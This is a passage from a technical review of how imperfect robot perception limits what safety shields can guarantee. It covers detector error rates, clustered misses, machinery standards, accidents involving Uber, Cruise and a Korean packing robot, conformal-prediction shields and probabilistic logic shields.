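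At very short range, a sensor that doesn't classify objects can detect them more reliably. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a robot that projects a laser line onto the floor and uses a camera to look for breaks in it. In trials with tools, factory parts and human body parts at four orientations, it detected every medium and large object. It missed the object in fewer than 5 per cent of all trials, mostly those with rubber bands and narrow cable ties at the far end of the line. For Rule 1, the designers could therefore redefine *near* as "something is within reach". The arm would then stop for chairs too, but it would also stop for a kneeling cook even if the detector didn't recognise the cook as a person.

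### Household and workplace objects

Rule 2 (no entering the handover area with a knife) depends on recognizing objects. Robot developers increasingly use open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user names in free text rather than for a fixed list of classes. These detectors can be accurate when trained on the objects in question. In *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly* (2026), one found 96.7 per cent of the 358 bolts, screws and other parts in a test set, and 92.1 per cent of its detections were correct. A conventional detector found 92.4 per cent of the parts. These rates count each part once per image.

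Detectors do worse on objects and conditions that their developers didn't prepare for. *Shaken, Not Stirred* (2025), a study of a bartending robot, found that a detector retrained on drinking glasses outperformed off-the-shelf open-vocabulary detectors, and concluded that the latter had not learned the concept of a glass drinking container. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025) tested six open-vocabulary detectors on photographs with altered brightness, noise, blur or compression. Severe degradation significantly reduced the performance of all six, but each was sensitive to different kinds, so a detector that tolerates a dim kitchen may still fail when the camera shakes.

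Measuring how often a system reports an object that isn't there requires searches for absent objects. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, had robots search their stored observations of apartments for named objects, many of which were not there. Existing systems that search by text or image similarity wrongly claimed to find at least 91 per cent of the absent objects. A shield that got *pick* from such a system would treat almost everything in the gripper as a knife, which is safe but would close the handover area to spatulas. The same errors would be dangerous for *put*, because a false *put* lifts the restriction. Paul and colleagues found that a second, visual check of each candidate made the search at least as reliable as an exhaustive one, with about a tenth of the detector calls.

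Designers can also ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, whether a label is true. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, gave Qwen2-VL frames from real recordings of robot arms and asked whether the arm had completed a given step of its task. Its yes-or-no answers matched the true labels 56.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Their own method, which measures how similar each image is to reference images, reached 94 per cent. The Qwen2-VL model they used dates from 2024 and has only 2 billion parameters, so larger and newer models may well do better. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, consider vision-language models too slow for continuous control that has to react quickly.

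A sorting robot in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) left the objects it missed where they were and put the ones it confused with others in the wrong place. A misread knife is a case of confusion. Rolland and colleagues note that monitors that look for unusual movements or images tend to overlook such errors, because a robot that grasps the wrong object often moves normally and changes only a few pixels of the camera image.

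### Evidence that misses cluster

Detector tests usually report one rate over all images. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, also counted separate events. They ran a lidar-based car detector on 1.4 hours of driving data, or 25,200 frames, and looked for misses that could lead to a collision with severe or fatal injuries. They found three, lasting 17 frames in total, so 14 of the 17 missed frames directly followed another. This suggests that a miss follows a miss about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent if misses were independent. Three events are too few for a good estimate, but the result is close to the 90 per cent assumed for the kitchen.

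When a detector repeatedly misses an object, the cause usually persists too. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) show a detector losing a car for three steps and then finding it again. It probably lost the car because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. They calculated the effect on a tracker, a program that follows objects from frame to frame. If the tracker assumes independent misses with a probability of 5 per cent, three misses in a row reduce its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9 to 11 per cent. If it assumes that misses persist, the estimate is still 87.5 per cent.

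However, modelling persistent misses hardly improved the tracker in their tests. With a strong detector, its overall accuracy score rose only from 86.4 to 86.6, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for objects hidden behind others. Modelling persistent false alarms helped much more, raising the score from 81.4 to 86.6. In one scene, the detector mistook a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a car for several frames. In the kitchen, it could mistake a coat on a hook for a person, which would stop the arm until someone took the coat away.

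Some errors do occur in isolation. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines a class of misses in which the detector misses an object in one frame but detects it in the frames before and after. In *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, whether errors are independent depends on their cause. Errors due to rain can count as independent because the drops change from moment to moment, but errors due to a car's reflective surface can't because the surface stays the same.

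Errors also cluster when a detector has many chances to see the same object. In *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026), a robot mapped a laboratory and recorded 35 of its 44 listed objects. A robot building a map normally sees each object in many frames. If it had an even chance of detecting an object in each frame, and frames were independent, it would miss the object in ten frames in a row less than once in a thousand times. But this robot missed nine of the 44, mostly small or thin objects that were hard to recognize at the camera's resolution, and more frames of the same kind would probably not have helped.

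Errors also concentrate in cases that tests under-represent. Agarwal and colleagues found that only 2 per cent of the people in their collected images were kneeling, squatting or bent double, partly because the labelling software discarded people whose joints it could not locate with confidence. On four measures, low poses passed this filter 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as others, although the measures can misidentify poses. If a detector finds 95 per cent of other people but only 60 per cent of crouching ones, its overall recall on a test set with 2 per cent crouching people is 94.3 per cent. Yet a cook kneeling next to the robot to clean an oven would face a 40 per cent miss rate for the whole job.

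Some safety engineers already treat a run of consecutive misses as the hazard. In the example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stationary one. Its tracker drops the other car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The kitchen robot with the ten-frame filter also needed a run of 14. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates misses as a random process that switches between two states, "detected" and "missed", and varies the average time spent in each up to 10 seconds. Designers can measure these durations in labelled video if someone records when each run of misses begins and ends.

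### What machinery standards require

Factories have long used sensors to keep people away from moving machines, and standards set how reliable those sensors must be. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) proposes a safety system intended for certification under ISO 13849-1, which grades the parts of a control system that carry out a safety function, such as stopping when someone approaches. Each of the standard's five performance levels corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

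| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, made level d the default for a robot's safety functions. The 2025 edition sets requirements for each function separately. The standard doesn't cover household robots, but level d is still a useful reference point.

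IEC 61496 covers devices that detect people without touching them, such as light curtains and laser scanners. The manufacturer declares the smallest object the device can detect, and testers place a test piece of that size, such as a cylinder, at points throughout the protected zone. This works because any large enough opaque object blocks a light beam, but no single test piece can represent all the people a learned detector has to recognize.

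The kitchen detector runs at ten frames per second with a 2 per cent miss rate, so it misses 720 frames during an hour spent beside a person. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The detector's hourly figure is about 700 million times that limit, but one counts missed frames and the other counts dangerous failures.

How often people are harmed depends on whether misses persist as well as on the per-frame miss rate. At ten of the earlier 50-frame visits an hour, independent misses would cause harm about 1.4 times in a million hours, which is within the range of level c. Persistent misses at the same per-frame rate would cause harm an expected 0.7 times an hour.

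Oboril and colleagues estimated a collision rate for cars by multiplying the rate of severe misses by the share of motorway driving in which a miss would cause a collision, about 20 per cent. Counting the 17 missed frames as 17 separate errors gives 12.1 errors per hour (their text has "per second", but the arithmetic gives hours) and one severe collision about every 25 minutes. Counting the three events instead gives one about every 2.3 hours. Both figures are pessimistic because the calculation assumes that every missed car is stationary and uses an academic detector with about 90 per cent recall. Oboril and colleagues also note that their method treats each frame as a new situation and should account for how long a miss lasts.

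Under ISO 13849-1, designers also calculate the hourly figure only from how often components break down, how many parallel channels the system has, and how many faults its self-tests catch. A dead camera chip counts as a failure, but a detector that runs as designed and misses a kneeling cook does not, so the figure can be excellent while the detector misses people every day. The car industry has a separate standard for such limitations, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". A kitchen robot with a certified computer may therefore satisfy level d on paper without any evidence about its *near* label. One practical response is to get *near* from a certified laser scanner and use the learned detector only to add restrictions.

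### How many error-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a detector makes an error with unknown probability p in each independent trial, and testers see no errors in n trials. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n trials finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate an error-free test would have less than a 5 per cent chance. A hundred error-free trials therefore support only the claim that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. With one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

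Suppose the kitchen robot's policy would take a knife to the handover area in one carry out of ten if the shield did not intervene. For the probability of a Rule 2 breach over 50 pick-ups to stay at or below 1 per cent, the detector could misread at most 0.2 per cent of knives, and showing this takes about 1,500 pick-ups with no misreadings. If the policy might take a knife there on every carry, the limit falls to 0.02 per cent and the test grows to about 15,000 pick-ups. The zero in the TaxiNet heading table rests on 2,101 images, so by the same bound it is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.14 per cent.

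For level d, the required testing is impractical. Showing that a detector has at most one dangerous failure in a million hours takes 3 million hours without one, or about 340 years for a single robot that runs day and night. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need about four months, and any change to the detector's software could make the earlier hours irrelevant. Manufacturers of conventional safety devices instead calculate the failure rate from the known rates of the components, but developers can't do this for a neural network's errors.

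The 3/n bound also requires independent trials. If testers film 100 visits of 300 frames each and see no misses, counting every frame as a trial gives a bound of 0.01 per cent. But if a detector that misses a person tends to miss them for the whole visit, the test contains only about 100 independent trials and the bound is 3 per cent. Rare conditions have even fewer trials. If 2 per cent of 1,500 independent trials involve a crouching person, only 30 test that case, and even with no misses the upper bound on the miss rate for crouching people is about 10 per cent.

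### Three accidents

As far as is publicly known, none of the machines in the following accidents had a temporal-logic shield, but a shield would have depended on the same kinds of labels.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the automated driving system had classified her.

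| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
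| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her until the impact, so a test that only counted missed detections would have found none. But whenever her class changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated a woman crossing the road as an object that had just appeared. None of the classes in the table is "pedestrian", so a shield whose rule began "if a pedestrian is ahead" would never have acted. A rule about any object moving into the lane would have needed the positions that the system discarded. As with the misread knife in Rule 2, a wrong label erased information that later correct data did not restore. According to the NTSB, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

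The system also deliberately suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to check the hazard or let the operator take over, because Uber was worried about false alarms. At 43 miles per hour, the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The operator was looking down until about one second before the crash. If a shield were upstream of such a delay, the theorem's premise about motors would fail, because the brakes would not carry out the shield's command in time.

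The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which braked but also struck her. According to the recall report Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator the following month, the software wrongly classed the impact as a collision from the side. The car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, so it did, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise changed the software to make the car stay where it was in such cases.

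Cruise's software used a single label to choose between two responses. The label was wrong, so the car executed the wrong response as designed. The impact, like a pick-up, lasted only a moment. A shield with the rule "after a frontal collision, do not move until someone gives clearance" would have let the car drive on, because no frontal collision was reported. Applying the rule to every collision removes the dependence on impact type but leaves the car standing in traffic after minor collisions, so designers have to choose which error they can accept.

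In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea grabbed a worker and crushed him against a conveyor belt. Yonhap, citing police, reported that the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box. But police officials quoted by the Associated Press described the robot as a simple machine for lifting boxes onto pallets. One of them denied that it had mistaken the man for a box and said that a box in his hands might have triggered it.

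If the officials were right, the sensor may have worked as designed by reporting that something was in the pick-up position. The error would then lie in what the label meant, and testing the sensor against its own specification wouldn't reveal it. A proposition called *box* that is true whenever any object interrupts a sensor can't support a rule about people. The worker had come to check the sensor, so he was within the robot's reach when the sensor's reports were already in doubt. Test data from normal operation would contain few such visits.

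## What can a shield guarantee if it acts on a set of possible states?

If a detector can mistake any state for any other, its reports rule nothing out, so the camera gives no useful information to a shield that tracks every state consistent with those reports. To make the camera useful, the shield has to discard unlikely states, and the designer then needs a limit on how often it discards the true one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, provides this limit by turning a classifier's single answer into a set of answers that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to build a shield.

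### How conformal prediction works

Suppose the kitchen robot's detector sorts each camera image into one of three classes, according to where the nearest person is: away, in the approach zone, or within reach. For each image, its neural network outputs three numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. They look like probabilities, but a class with an output of 0.9 need not be right nine times out of ten. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to get a guarantee from such numbers anyway:

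1. Collect n calibration images that the network did not see in training, and label each with its true class.
2. Give each image a score, which is 1 minus the network's output for the true class. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new image, predict the set of all classes whose output is at least 1 − q.

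The predicted set then contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α.

With 19 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 0.7 and the outputs for a new image are 0.55 for away, 0.35 for the approach zone and 0.10 for within reach, the predicted set is {away, approach zone}, because only those two outputs reach 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they are listed (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*). Images drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. When the images are exchangeable, the new image's score for its true class is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The set omits the true class only if this score is one of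 the top two, which has probability 2/20, or 0.1.

This argument does not depend on the network's quality, so the guarantee holds even for a bad network, but the sets are then large. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, consider the choice of score the most important practical decision, because a poor score also leads to large sets.

The number of calibration images, n, limits how small the error rate α can be. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is larger than n, no calibration score has that rank, and the set must contain every class. An error rate of 5 per cent therefore requires at least 19 images, and 0.1 per cent requires 999.

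Coverage is also an average over the calibration sets the designers might have collected, but a robot has only one. With 19 images and α = 0.05, about one calibration set in seven gives a threshold whose true coverage is below 90 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 images. With that many, a 90 per cent target typically gives true coverage between 88 and 92 per cent.

### A shield for every state in the set

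Scarbro and colleagues start from a shield for a robot that always knows its state. For each state s and action a, a model checker calculates σ(s, a), the probability that the robot reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if it takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a in s if σ(s, a) is at most a chosen limit λ. With λ = 0, it allows only actions after which the robot can certainly stay safe for that many steps.

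The conformal shield replaces the known state with the predicted set S and allows an action only if the first shield would allow it in every state of the set:

allowed(S) = the intersection of allowed(s) over all s in S.

Rule 1 requires the arm to be still at the next step whenever a person is within reach. In this example, the abstraction includes the approach zone and the arm is moving slowly. The joint encoders report the arm's speed, so only the person's position is uncertain.

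| Nearest person | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| away | brake, hold speed, speed up |
| in the approach zone | brake, hold speed |
| within reach | brake |

For the image above, an ordinary shield would act on the most likely class, "away", and let the arm speed up. If the person is actually in the approach zone, they may be within reach at the next step, when the arm is too fast to stop in time. The conformal shield acts on {away, approach zone} and allows only braking or holding speed, which is safe in both cases. If the network's prediction were less certain and the set contained all three classes, the shield would allow only braking.

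This shield always leaves an action available, because braking is safe wherever the person is. An aircraft beside the centre line of a taxiway has no action that is safe in every state. If the predicted set contains one state in which it must turn left and another in which it must turn right, no action is safe in both, so the shield leaves none available.

The predicted set can also be empty. An accurate network has low scores, so its threshold q is also low. With q = 0.4, a class needs an output of at least 0.6, and no class in the kitchen image reaches that. By convention, the intersection of no sets contains everything, so a literal implementation would allow every action on an image the network is unsure about. The designers should make the shield brake in this case, or use a score that always puts at least one class in the set, such as the adaptive score that Angelopoulos and Bates describe.

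### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 of Scarbro and colleagues concerns the first shield, on a robot with perfect perception. It assumes that the shield allows at least one action in the starting state and that the robot never gets stuck. Then, whichever allowed actions the policy chooses, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

An allowed action leads to an unsafe state in one step with probability at most λ. Otherwise the robot reaches a safe state, and since the robot never gets stuck, the shield allows some action there too. The probability of still being safe is therefore multiplied by at least 1 − λ at each step.

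With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, which is almost no guarantee. A bound of 1 per cent would require a λ of about 0.0003. Scarbro and colleagues show that no better bound holds for all systems, using an example with one safe state and one action that leads to an unsafe state with probability λ each time it is taken. A particular robot may be much safer than this, but its designers have to calculate that from its own model.

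The assumption about getting stuck is a strong one. Suppose a shield checks five steps ahead, and a car that can no longer stop will reach a cliff in six. The shield allowed the action that led here because the cliff was beyond its lookahead. One step later, every action leads to the cliff within five steps, so the shield blocks them all. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which an allowed action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Earlier probabilistic shields avoid getting stuck by comparing each action with the safest one available in the same state, so they always allow at least one action. But when every action is dangerous, they allow a dangerous one, so they don't guarantee any limit on the risk over a whole run.

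Scarbro and colleagues describe two guarantees they would like to have under imperfect perception, but leave proving them to future work. The local guarantee is that an action allowed by the conformal shield satisfies σ(s, a) ≤ λ in the true state with probability at least 1 − α. Even this would be optimistic, since σ assumes that the robot perceives perfectly from the next step on. The global guarantee would bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state over a whole run.

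The local guarantee would follow easily if the calibration images were exchangeable with the images that the shielded robot sees, which roughly means that both came from the same distribution. But the shield changes the robot's actions, and therefore the states it visits and the images it sees. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) had already pointed out that data collected with one controller no longer match what the robot sees once engineers use those data to build another controller. In the kitchen, the designers might collect calibration images while the arm runs without a shield and the cooks keep their distance. When the shielded arm starts stopping for people, the cooks may lean across it, and the detector would then get far more images of people at close range.

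Scarbro and colleagues suggest an iterative procedure in which the designers calibrate, run the shielded robot in simulation to collect new images, and calibrate again on those images. Each new threshold changes the shield, which changes the images the robot collects. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure converges, or that the guarantee holds if it does.

### The taxiing experiment

The experiment repeats the TaxiNet task of following a taxiway's centre line by camera. Scarbro and colleagues placed a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, at random positions on a taxiway in the simulator Gazebo and saved 5,500 images, each with the robot's true position and heading. They used 60 per cent of the images for training, 10 per cent for validation, and 15 per cent (825 images) each for calibration and testing. The 15 states combine five bands of distance from the line with three headings. The robot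 can go straight, left or right, and in 10 per cent of steps it does something other than what the controller chose.

The perfect-perception shield looked five steps ahead. For each combination of λ (0.3, 0.2 or 0.1) and α (0.05, 0.01 or 0.005), Scarbro and colleagues computed a confusion matrix from the test images, with predicted sets in place of single classes. They then used the model checker PRISM to calculate the probabilities of failing (leaving the taxiway or turning too far), getting stuck, and completing the run, for runs of up to 30 steps. They repeated this for policies that choose the most dangerous, a random or the safest allowed action. The baseline was a shield that treats the network's top prediction as correct.

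A higher coverage target made failure less likely and getting stuck more likely, because larger sets leave fewer actions that are safe in every state they contain. The robot seldom got stuck with 95 per cent coverage and completed more runs than the baseline, but with 99 or 99.5 per cent it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than the baseline. A smaller λ had a similar effect, and at 95 per cent coverage it reduced failures with only a small increase in stuck runs.

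Failures fell partly because some runs ended early when the robot got stuck, so it could not leave the taxiway later. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the robot does when stuck. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another image, going straight, halting or alerting an operator, but their model ends the run there. Halting on an empty taxiway is safe, but going straight may not be.

The model uses the measured frequency of each set in each state instead of the coverage theorem, so its failure probabilities don't depend on the unproved guarantee, but the samples behind them are small. With 825 calibration images, the threshold for 99.5 per cent coverage is the fourth-highest score, and the test set has only about 55 images per state if the states are equally common. Like the TaxiNet analysis, the model leaves out errors that persist from one frame to the next.

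### Average coverage and coverage in the dangerous state

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all images. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90 and 10 per cent of a population. If the predicted sets always contain the true label for the first group and never do for the second, overall coverage is 90 per cent.

The same can happen with Rule 1. Suppose a person is within reach in 4 per cent of the kitchen images. If the set contains the true class in 99 per cent of the other images but never when someone is within reach, its coverage is 0.96 × 0.99, or 95 per cent. A shield with this detector meets its target of 95 per cent but never protects a person within reach. Scoring each class as 1 minus the network's output, as Scarbro and colleagues also do, makes this imbalance more likely. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this score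 tends to give too little coverage to hard cases and too much to easy ones.

Designers can instead calibrate each class separately. They compute one threshold from the images with a person within reach, another from those with a person in the approach zone, and a third from the rest. At run time the true class is unknown, so the method includes every class whose score is low enough for that class's threshold. The guarantee then holds within every class, so if a person is within reach, the set contains "within reach" with probability at least 1 − α.

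The error rates can also differ between classes. If the shield brakes on an empty set, leaving "away" out of the set when nobody is near only makes the arm more cautious, so an error rate of 20 per cent may be acceptable for that class. Leaving out "within reach" when someone is within reach can break Rule 1, so its error rate should be much lower, say 0.1 per cent. That rate requires at least 999 independent images of people within reach, and images of empty kitchens don't count towards this number.

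Separate thresholds also solve part of the problem that Scarbro and colleagues left open. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that they stay valid when the proportions of the classes change, though the sets are larger. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) tested this on photographs of animals. The 2,000 calibration images were 10 per cent birds, 30 per cent cats and 60 per cent dogs, but each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, coverage could fall far below its target with a common threshold, while separate thresholds maintained the target coverage.

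A shield changes these proportions when it makes the robot visit some states more often than before. A separate threshold for each state keeps its coverage under any policy, as long as the distribution of images within each state stays the same. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build their later shield, in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, on per-state probabilities for the same reason. In the taxiing experiment, per-state thresholds with 99.5 per cent coverage in each of the 15 states would need at least 199 calibration images per state, or 2,985 in all, instead of 825.

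The mix of images within a state can also change. "Within reach" includes both a cook at arm's length and a cook leaning over the gripper, and the shield may make the second more common. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) treats a similar problem for a controller that predicts where other agents will move. It divides the possible inputs into regions, calibrates separately in each, and widens the error bound according to the region's size and an assumed limit on how quickly the errors can change within it. Such a limit is hard to justify for camera images.

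Coverage within a class is still an average over everyone in that class. A set that includes "within reach" for 99 per cent of people within reach may do so for only 60 per cent of those who are crouching. The designers can compute a second threshold from images of crouching people and include "within reach" whenever the score is below the larger of the two thresholds, so the robot doesn't have to recognize the posture. For 99 per cent coverage, they need at least 99 images of crouching people. If only 2 per cent of images of people show someone crouching, as in the collection of Agarwal and colleagues, they need about 5,000 images of people to get that many. They can repeat this for any case they think of, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that guaranteed coverage for every possible image is impossible in general.

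Old calibration images are also not enough for a new kitchen that could differ in arbitrary ways. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without labelled data from the new setting, no rule can find the right threshold for every class under all such changes, so someone has to label images from the kitchen where the robot will work.

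### From one step to a whole run

A robot acts on a new predicted set at each step. If each set omits the true state with probability at most α, then over T steps the expected number of omissions and the probability of at least one omission are both at most Tα. These bounds hold even if the errors are correlated. In the kitchen, the shield for Rule 1 has λ = 0, so a breach requires at least one omission and also has probability at most Tα. If λ is above zero, the bound on the probability of a breach is Tα plus the bound from Theorem 1.

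Over 30 steps, the sum is 15 per cent for an α of 0.5 per cent and 150 per cent for an α of 5 per cent, and a bound of 150 per cent guarantees nothing. A detector that runs at ten frames per second makes 36,000 predictions an hour. Keeping the probability of an omission below 1 per cent for that hour would require an α of about 1 in 3.6 million and at least 3.6 million calibration images.

Neighbouring frames don't count as separate images, just as they don't in tests of the error rate. One frame from a random moment of each of many runs would be enough, if the runs are exchangeable and equally long. The coverage then holds for a random moment of a new run, and the expected number of omissions over that run is still at most Tα.

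The number of steps matters less for Rule 2 (no entering the handover area with a knife) because the shield needs the set only when the gripper closes. If the set contains "knife", the shield blocks the handover area until the encoders show an open gripper. The relevant error is a set that omits "knife" when the gripper picks one up. To keep the probability of any such error over 50 pick-ups to at most 1 per cent, α has to be 0.02 per cent, which takes 4,999 calibration pick-ups of knives.

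The 4,999 pick-ups are a third of the 15,000 error-free pick-ups needed earlier to show the same error rate, but they support a weaker claim. Coverage holds on average over calibration sets, and about 37 per cent of sets this size would give a threshold with a true error rate above 0.02 per cent. With 15,000 pick-ups, a detector with an error rate above that limit has only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

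#### Calibrating on runs

Designers can calibrate on whole runs instead of adding up errors. They record K runs, score every frame, keep only the highest score from each run, and set the threshold from these K scores in the usual way. If a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, every predicted set in it contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α. Nineteen runs are enough for a 95 per cent guarantee, and the frames within a run may depend on each other in any way.

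The method suits errors that cluster. In the earlier example, a person stands beside the arm for 50 frames and the miss rate is 2 per cent, so the sum Tα is 100 per cent. When misses persist, however, they affect only 11 per cent of visits, and calibration on whole visits would reflect this. The drawback is a higher threshold, because each run is scored by its worst frame. If more than a fraction α of runs contain a frame in which the network gives the true class an output near zero, nearly every set will contain all three classes and the arm will hardly move.

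Research on monitoring uses the same idea with a different score. Signal temporal logic applies temporal operators to measured quantities such as distances. It gives each run a number called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and larger if the margin is wider. The monitor in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) predicts the rest of a run from the part it has seen. The score of a calibration run is the robustness of the predicted run minus that of the actual one, so a positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic. With the chosen probability, the actual robustness is at least the predicted robustness minus the threshold.

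That monitor takes the observed part of the run as given and allows for uncertainty only about the future, but the score can also account for wrong measurements. Suppose the rule is that a moving arm stays more than 1 metre from people. In one calibration run, the reported distance never falls below 1.3 metres, while the true distance falls to 1.1. The reported robustness is 0.3 and the true robustness is 0.1, so the score is the difference, 0.2. If the highest score in 19 calibration runs is 0.25, then a new run's true robustness is at least its reported robustness minus 0.25, with 95 per cent probability. This guarantee no longer applies if the arm then has to stay at least 1.25 metres from reported people to allow for the error, because the extra distance produces different runs from those in the calibration set and exchangeability fails again.

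*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) adjusts the threshold to account for differences between calibration runs and new ones. Each of the 50 repetitions of its experiments used 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs from a shifted distribution. This kind of adjustment needs a limit on the size of the shift, and a shield's designers would have to establish that limit for the behaviour the shield itself causes.

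A bound can also be independent of the robot's path. If each calibration kitchen's score is the detector's worst error at any place where the robot could stand, the score doesn't depend on the policy, and the kitchens are the units that have to be exchangeable. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) presents assurances for robot navigation that are meant to hold in new environments and under the shift caused by the robot's own behaviour, which it says earlier work often ignored. This is harder for a kitchen robot because people's positions and postures are also part of the environment, and cooks react to what the arm does.

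*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead lets the robot become more cautious as its errors accumulate. Its guarantee assumes that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that after enough errors the robot can return to behaviour with a low error rate, for example by slowing down. The robot also has to find out when it was wrong. A legged robot finds out whether it predicted the ground correctly once it has walked over it, but the kitchen arm usually doesn't learn that it missed a person unless it touches them.

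## What can a shield guarantee if it tracks probabilities?

Scarbro and Mangal point out that a shield tracking only the belief support, the set of states the system may be in, treats a state with a probability of 0.49 and one with a probability of 0.0001 alike. A shield can use this difference if it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over those states. Its guarantee then depends on where the probabilities come from and how the shield combines them from one step to the next.

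### Weighing actions by the detector's confidence

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) feed a detector's probabilities directly into the shield. A neural network turns the camera image into probabilities for facts such as "there is an obstacle in front". A program in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts and rules carry probabilities, then calculates how likely each action is to be safe. In the paper's example, a car has an obstacle in front of it with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

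This shield doesn't block actions. It changes how often the policy chooses them. If π(a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in the current state, the shielded policy picks it with probability

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe),

where P(safe) is the sum of π(a) × P(safe | a) over all actions.

Suppose the kitchen arm is moving, the detector gives a probability of 0.3 that a person is within reach, and the policy would hold speed 80 per cent of the time and brake otherwise. Holding speed is safe under Rule 1 (the arm is still whenever a person is within reach) with probability 0.7, and braking is always safe. The policy's probability of acting safely, P(safe), is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76. The shielded policy still holds speed with probability 0.56 / 0.76, or 74 per cent, so its probability of acting safely rises only from 76 to 78 per cent.

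Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one in every state, because the shield shifts probability from actions that are less safe than average to actions that are safer than average. But they calculate safety from the program's own probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy is safer in the world if the detector is wrong. Suppose a car is about to swerve left or right with equal probability, and swerving into an obstacle always causes a crash. The only obstacle is on the left, but the detector confuses the sides and gives an obstacle a probability of 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. The shield then makes the car go left 90 per cent of the time. Safety as calculated by the program rises from 50 to 82 per cent, while the true probability of a crash rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

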